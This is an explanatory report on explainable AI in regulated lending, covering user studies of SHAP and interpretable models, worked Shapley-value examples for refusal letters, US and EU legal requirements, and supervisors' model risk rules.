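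Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. At most 5.6% could accurately describe what the scores in any of the charts meant. Some participants saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but were no less willing to deploy it. Overall, about two thirds of participants leaned towards deployment.

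GAM users read their charts more accurately and with less mental effort than SHAP users did, which supports Rudin's preference for interpretable models. The result would be stronger if it came from independent researchers, since Nori and others on the study team had developed the GAM software.

A faulty model can also mislead experts in their own field. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American hospital clinicians to each diagnose nine patients with acute respiratory failure from written descriptions. According to the magazine The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians received explanations with the AI's predictions and 231 received predictions alone.

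Clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations than when they worked unaided. Their accuracy fell 11.3 points below the unaided level when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model, and adding explanations did not prevent the drop. An explanation that shows a model relying on something irrelevant helps only if the reader recognizes it as irrelevant and overrules the model.

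### Deciding better

Explanations can make people trust a model more without improving their decisions. Suppose a model is right about 80% of loan applicants, and officers follow its advice 80% of the time when it is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong. If they decide correctly whenever they reject wrong advice, they are right 74% of the time. If explanations then persuade them to follow 90% of all advice, right or wrong, they are still right 74% of the time, because the gain from following more good advice equals the loss from following more bad advice.

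If a study showed these officers only correct advice, it would report that explanations raised their accuracy from 80% to 90%. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has this weakness. Its title reports a benefit, but the paper acknowledges that participants saw only cases in which the advice was correct.

Researchers also often credit the explanation with the benefit of the prediction. Comparing people who get explained advice with people who get no advice measures both effects together, as in the clinicians' study with its gain of 4.4 points. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study that separates the two effects, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. The surgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's predictions, and 88.5% when they also saw a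 map of the important pixels. The last increase was not statistically significant.

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, have reached similar conclusions. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024) found that people classify cases better with explained AI advice, but that the explanations are not the main reason. The size of the effect also depended on the studies' risk of bias. A larger analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), covers 4,589 participants in comparisons with unaided decisions and 7,706 in comparisons with unexplained AI advice. It also found that people perform better on average with explained advice. However, *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities* (2025) describes the evidence on feature-based explanations as inconclusive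 for tasks such as predicting loan repayment.

More engaging explanations do not necessarily stop people from relying too much on AI. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) studied an assistant that lets people ask questions about a model's advice. People still relied on the AI too much, partly because the explanations made them feel that they understood it and could trust it. Participants who scored higher on an objective test of how the features worked performed better with the AI, but this is only a correlation, and more capable participants may have done better at both.

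### What professionals want from a model

Even if explanations rarely improve decisions, professionals may refuse to use a model without them. Hammann and Wouters (2025), in *Explainability Versus Accuracy of Machine Learning Models*, studied 40 cost experts at a German car manufacturer. Each expert chose a model for estimating production costs in 16 scenarios, after seeing how accurate the models had been on the company's own data:

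| Model | Average error | Rated explainability (out of 7) | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates from similar past products | 13.8 | 6.7 | 27% |
| Linear regression | 11.0 | 6.1 | 47% |
| Gradient-boosted model | 8.8 | 2.7 | 26% |

In nearly three quarters of cases, the experts gave up accuracy for a model they could explain. The linear model's error was 25% higher than the boosted model's, and the error of the estimates from past products was 58% higher.

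Hammann and Wouters expected explainability to matter more when a task is uncertain, meaning that people lack some of the information they need. The experts rated its importance relative to accuracy on a 10-point scale. Their ratings were about 0.9 points higher early in a product's development than late, and 0.4 points higher when the project was unpredictable. Whether an earlier version of the car existed made no clear difference.

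The evidence for the theory is therefore moderate. One of the two largest effects, also about 0.9 points, came from costs being far above target, which may have more to do with having to justify the figures than with uncertainty. The effect of unpredictability also disappeared when Hammann and Wouters inferred the experts' priorities from their choice of models. The study measured preferences, not whether explainable models led to better cost estimates. The experiments on apartment prices suggest some caution here, because seeing the formula made people worse at handling unusual cases, where they might most want to see it.

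Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, interviewed 20 finance professionals, mostly in Europe, and asked them to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance with regulations, cost and speed. The interviewees generally treated accuracy and compliance as preconditions, while ease of understanding determined whether colleagues would adopt a system. The rankings were used to start conversations and were not tested statistically, so the study shows how some professionals reason but does not measure how common each view is.

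One interviewee showed SHAP plots for a credit model to a business team that was used to regression coefficients. The team did not understand the plots, so the interviewee sorted the features' effects into simple categories such as "linear" and "inverse". Others use language models to put Shapley values into plain words. This may make the values easier to read, but somebody has to check that the wording matches the numbers.

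### How far the results carry over to real work

The best-controlled experiments are often the least realistic. The people who priced apartments were not estate agents, and the teachers who predicted a model's output were making predictions that affected no real student. A loan officer who uses the same model every day for a year might learn when to distrust it, but few studies give people that chance. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) examined 74 studies of people working with AI and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned whether their decisions had been right. Only three of those 10 tracked how people's use of the AI changed over time.

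Many studies also measure trust or satisfaction instead of performance. In the first apartment experiment, people reported more confidence in the two-feature formula than in the eight-feature black box, but followed both equally closely. The review of medical imaging rated only eight studies, or 15.7%, at low risk of bias. One of these found that people understood and trusted counterfactual images more than LIME explanations, but its participants were not medical experts.

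### Who benefits from explanations

The clearest benefit is for people who need to predict what a tiny model will do. The two-feature formula had a large advantage, which appeared again in the second apartment experiment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that this could help field workers who apply simple decision rules.

Better post-hoc explanations can also help people work with a black box. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2019) trained a model in a way that improves its explanations. Participants needed an average of 8.0 steps to complete a task with this model and 11.5 with a normally trained one. The training changed both the model and its explanations, so some of the gain may come from the model itself being easier to work with.

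Explanations may also help experienced data scientists. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, people who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the flawed model. A bank would therefore probably gain more from giving explanations to the team that validates its models than from attaching a SHAP chart to every application.

A short warning may be more useful than an explanation to the officers who decide individual cases. In the last apartment experiment, the message about an unusual combination of rooms moved people's estimates away from the model's inflated price by about a third of a standard deviation. A lender could flag unusual applicants in the same way, whatever kind of model it uses.

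## Practice in regulated lending: what is required and what is done

Lenders want accurate credit models because they lose money both on bad loans and on good customers they turn away. In many countries they must also tell applicants why they were refused. Supervisors also expect banks to check that their models still work as the economy changes. So a credit model has to be accurate, explainable and robust, and the people who check each property need different things from an explanation.

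### What applicants, validators and supervisors need

An applicant needs to know which data the lender used to decide their application, whether those data were correct, and what would have changed the result. The bank's validation team, which works independently of the developers, needs to understand the model's general behavior well enough to judge whether the effects of its inputs make sense, where it is likely to fail, and whether it is fit for its intended use.

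A supervisor needs enough evidence to judge whether a bank is obeying the law and holding enough capital. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), reports that when a firm had to justify decisions to clients, investors or auditors, the Swiss supervisor FINMA examined what drove the model's results and how the model behaved under different conditions.

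One explanation rarely works for all three. A validator learns little about the model as a whole from one applicant's SHAP chart, and the thirty curves of an EBM don't show an applicant what to do next.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. These must be the principal reasons and must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" (rule quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials*, 2023).

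In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) told lenders that they must give accurate reasons for adverse credit decisions even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), it warned lenders against picking reasons from its sample forms when those reasons do not accurately describe the decision.

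The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular in May 2025, but Regulation B still requires specific and accurate reasons for refusal. The regulation changed on 21 July 2026, but none of the three main changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, concerns those reasons. One removes the "effects test", under which a lender could break the rule through a neutral policy that disadvantaged a protected group. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* reports that a new circular on complex algorithms was issued in May 2026, but its description closely matches the withdrawn circular, so the magazine may have confused the two.

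### Turning attributions into reasons

Many lenders could produce these reasons by listing the features with the largest Shapley values. The loan example shows how such a list can mislead an applicant.

Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 25%. As before, half of all applicants have a late payment, but now only 10% have high debt, and the two are independent. The average risk is 22.5%. An applicant with both problems has a risk of 70%. For this applicant, high debt has a Shapley value of 29.25 points and the late payment has 18.25. The letter would therefore give high debt as the main reason and the late payment as the second.

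Rerunning the model shows what would have changed the decision:

| Applicant's record | Predicted risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Late payment and high debt | 70% | Refused |
| Late payment, low debt | 30% | Refused |
| No late payment, high debt | 20% | Accepted |
| Neither problem | 10% | Accepted |

An applicant who read the letter, paid off the debt and reapplied would be refused again. Removing the late payment is the only single change that would get the application approved, and the applicant can't do that unless the record is wrong.

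High debt ranks first here because few applicants have it, so it sets this applicant apart from the average more than the late payment does. In the original example, where half of applicants had high debt, the late payment ranked first, although the model, the applicant and the decision were the same.

The lender could instead compare the applicant with people it accepts. None of them has a late payment and 10% have high debt, so their average risk is 11%. The late payment then gets 36.5 points and debt gets 22.5, which is the more useful order. But the applicant still can't tell from these numbers that paying off the debt would not be enough. The lender has to rerun the model to find that out.

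A readable model can have the same problem. With the additive formula 2.5 + 35L + 25D and the same applicants, debt gets 22.5 points and the late payment gets 17.5. But the lender can at least see from the weights that removing the late payment would lower the predicted risk by 35 points, while reducing the debt would lower it by 25.

Marginal Shapley values fit the wording of Regulation B better than conditional ones, because a lender that based a reason on a conditional value could be naming a factor that the model never scored. Sampling error can also affect the stated reasons, so the lender needs to check that they don't depend on which background records the software drew.

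### What the EU's highest court requires

In the European Union, the right to an explanation comes partly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The EU Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025) on what a company must tell someone about an automated credit assessment.

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found CK not creditworthy. Yet the information the agency later gave CK suggested that CK's credit standing was very good. The agency said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and argued that trade secrecy protected the rest.

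An Austrian court found in 2019 that the agency had not explained enough, but the city authority in Vienna refused to enforce the decision. CK challenged the refusal. The Vienna court hearing that challenge appointed an expert, who recommended that the agency disclose:

- the personal data it had used;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value it had assigned to CK for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

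The expert also wanted CK to see scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after, so that CK could check that the information was accurate. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this disclosure EU law required.

The Court held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must let people tell which of their data the company used. The company must give one even if its model is complicated. A complex formula, or a description of every step of the calculation, is not enough, because most people could not understand it.

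The Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result. The lender could write to the loan applicant that it would have accepted the same application without the late payment, but not if only the debt had been lower. This counterfactual explanation avoids the mistake in the SHAP-based letter.

A company that claims information is a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The Court found that EU law does not allow national rules that generally deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

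The judgment does not require lenders to use interpretable models. An EBM's formula might satisfy a validation team, but the lender would still have to put it into plain language for the applicant. A lender with a black box must also show that its explanation describes what the model actually did. Rerunning the model with changed data shows this for those particular changes. A LIME explanation describes an approximation to the model, so it is less clearly an account of the procedure the lender applied.

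The Court linked the right to an explanation to the applicant's right to contest the decision. A counterfactual is of limited help in contesting a refusal, because it does not prove that the refusal was wrong. The Court also noted that people have a separate right to see their personal data and check its accuracy. That right may be more useful to many applicants.

### The EU AI Act after the 2026 amendment

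Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* adds another right to an explanation. If a decision made using a high-risk AI system significantly affects someone, they can require the organization that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act lists credit assessment as a high-risk use.

In July 2026, the European Union postponed the main requirements for these systems. The National Law Review reports that the start date for credit assessment moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amendment did not change Article 86, which therefore keeps the general start date of 2 August 2026 given in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended text. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. It is unclear whether a refused applicant can use Article 86 before then, though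 the GDPR right already applies.

The Act also exempts a private lender's existing credit model unless the lender significantly changes its design on or after 2 December 2027. Lenders that refit their models every few months will need to know whether a refit counts as a significant change. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out a similar difficulty in bank supervision, where rules require a process for model changes but do not make clear what counts as a change in an AI model that updates itself.

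### Rules for banks' models

Bank supervisors also have rules on model risk, the risk of losses from decisions based on faulty or misused models. The US agencies replaced theirs on 17 April 2026. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a validation team should assess whether a model's design is sound, compare its predictions with actual outcomes, and keep monitoring it as customers and markets change. The agencies list out-of-time testing, which checks a model's predictions on data from a later period than its training data, as one option for developers.

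The guidance does not require models to be interpretable. When studying a model's theoretical construction is impractical, it offers "interpretability measures" and comparison with other models as alternatives. It covers traditional statistical models and most machine learning, but not generative AI or AI agents. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for failing to follow it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

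The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew the 2011 guidance in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), along with its handbook on the subject and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring. Two of the six national guidelines that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed are therefore no longer in force.

Canada has gone further on explanation. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published a draft of its guideline E-23 in November 2023. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the office explicitly expected validators, in that draft, to ensure that the people concerned can understand a model. The office issued the final guideline in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027.

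Supervisors differ most on models that a bank buys. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates treats a purchased model as unfit for use if the bank does not fully understand it. Japan's guidance allows validation based on the best information available. The new US guidance acknowledges that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods, but still recommends that the bank understand the model's design and performance.

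### The case for relaxing explainability rules

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that many existing rules require explainability without mentioning it. Directors have to understand their bank's models well enough to challenge them, developers have to document the theory and assumptions, and validators have to judge whether the design is sound. Deep neural networks may be unable to meet these requirements if supervisors interpret them strictly. The rules also require closer scrutiny of riskier models. Models that are hard to explain are likely to get a high risk rating, and therefore to face the strictest explainability requirements.

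Using SHAP, LIME or counterfactuals does not fully solve this. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five weaknesses of explanation techniques:

- They can misrepresent how the model reached its decision.
- Small changes to the data can produce very different explanations.
- An explanation may not hold for a wider population.
- There is no generally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete.
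- A misleading explanation can look plausible.

The list is fair for the techniques as a group but does not apply equally to each. A counterfactual produced by rerunning the model accurately shows how the model responds to that change. Its weakness is that many other changes may have the same effect, including some the applicant cannot make. Exact Shapley values are accurate for their value function, and the main danger is that people misread them.

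The paper quotes international insurance supervisors, who suggest telling a customer that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. This wording is easy to misread, and Shapley values can't always be turned into percentages. In the original loan example, a late payer with low debt gets +13.75 points for the late payment and −16.25 for the low debt, a total of −2.5. As shares of that total, the late payment accounts for −550% and the debt for 650%. Ignoring the signs gives a more reasonable-looking 46% and 54%, but hides that one feature raised the risk and the other lowered it.

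Complex models can perform better than simple ones, so Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that banning those that are hard to explain could prevent banks from managing risk well and serving customers better. They suggest that supervisors first ask developers to justify any complex model by comparing it with simpler ones in scenarios with substantially different inputs. Supervisors could then allow a model that falls somewhat short of the explainability standard if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better".

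On ordinary consumer credit data, an EBM performs nearly as well as the best black boxes, so few models would qualify for a waiver if the bank had to compare them with an EBM. A bank that compared its black box only with logistic regression would find a larger gap, so the choice of comparison could determine whether the model qualifies. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also cite a Canadian report that questions whether complex models are always more accurate.

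They would attach several safeguards to any waiver:

- frequent tests of whether the model gives stable and repeatable results, including tests by outsiders;
- continuous monitoring of its output;
- stronger controls on data, and human oversight;
- circuit breakers, which automatically stop the model in extreme or unexpected conditions;
- for high-impact uses, readiness to stop using the model quickly if it starts to perform badly.

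Monitoring would catch some failures sooner than others. A monitor can detect a sudden rise in applicants with high debt on the day it happens. But if late payers with low debt start to default more often, the bank finds out only when their loans go bad, which may take months. Until then, the model's inputs and output can look normal. This delay affects interpretable models too, so a bank should require monitoring for them as well as for black boxes.

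Human oversight is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, as the experiments on apartment prices and medical diagnosis suggest.

### Models that set a bank's capital

Some banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. A model that underestimates risk lets the bank hold too little. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has used machine learning to calculate capital for credit risk.

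As a compromise, they suggest that supervisors could allow complex models of this kind only for certain types of risk and loan, or subject them to a stricter output floor. The output floor limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement below the standard method's figure. The international Basel III rules set the floor at 72.5% of that figure. If the standard method requires €100 million and the bank's model gives €60 million, the bank must hold €72.5 million. An 85% floor would raise this to €85 million.

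A floor limits the damage from a faulty model without requiring anyone to understand the model, but it reduces the bank's reward for building a better one. It protects depositors and the financial system, but not an applicant whom the same model wrongly refuses.

### What firms use

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed British financial firms in 2024. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the firms' most widely used explanation methods were feature importance, which ranks features by their effect on the model overall, and SHAP. A 2023 European Banking Authority report also lists counterfactual explanations among the methods banks use for machine learning models.

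In the British survey, half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because other companies had supplied the models. Using another company's model also limits which explanations a lender can compute. TreeSHAP needs access to the trees, so a lender that can only send records to a vendor and receive scores has to use a slower sampling method or ask the vendor for explanations. The mobile operator in CK's case similarly relied on a score that another company had calculated.

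These surveys show which methods firms use, but a firm can use SHAP and still send applicants misleading reasons. A supervisor could check for this by sampling refusal letters, recomputing the explanations with different background data, and rerunning the model with the inputs cited as reasons changed to see whether the decisions change.

In *Project Noor*, the BIS Innovation Hub and its partners, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority, aim to produce a prototype that supervisors can use to check the transparency, fairness and robustness of banks' AI models. Banks would remain responsible for explaining their models, and the partners do not aim to set standards through the project. In August 2026, the BIS listed the project as ongoing and reported no results on its project page.
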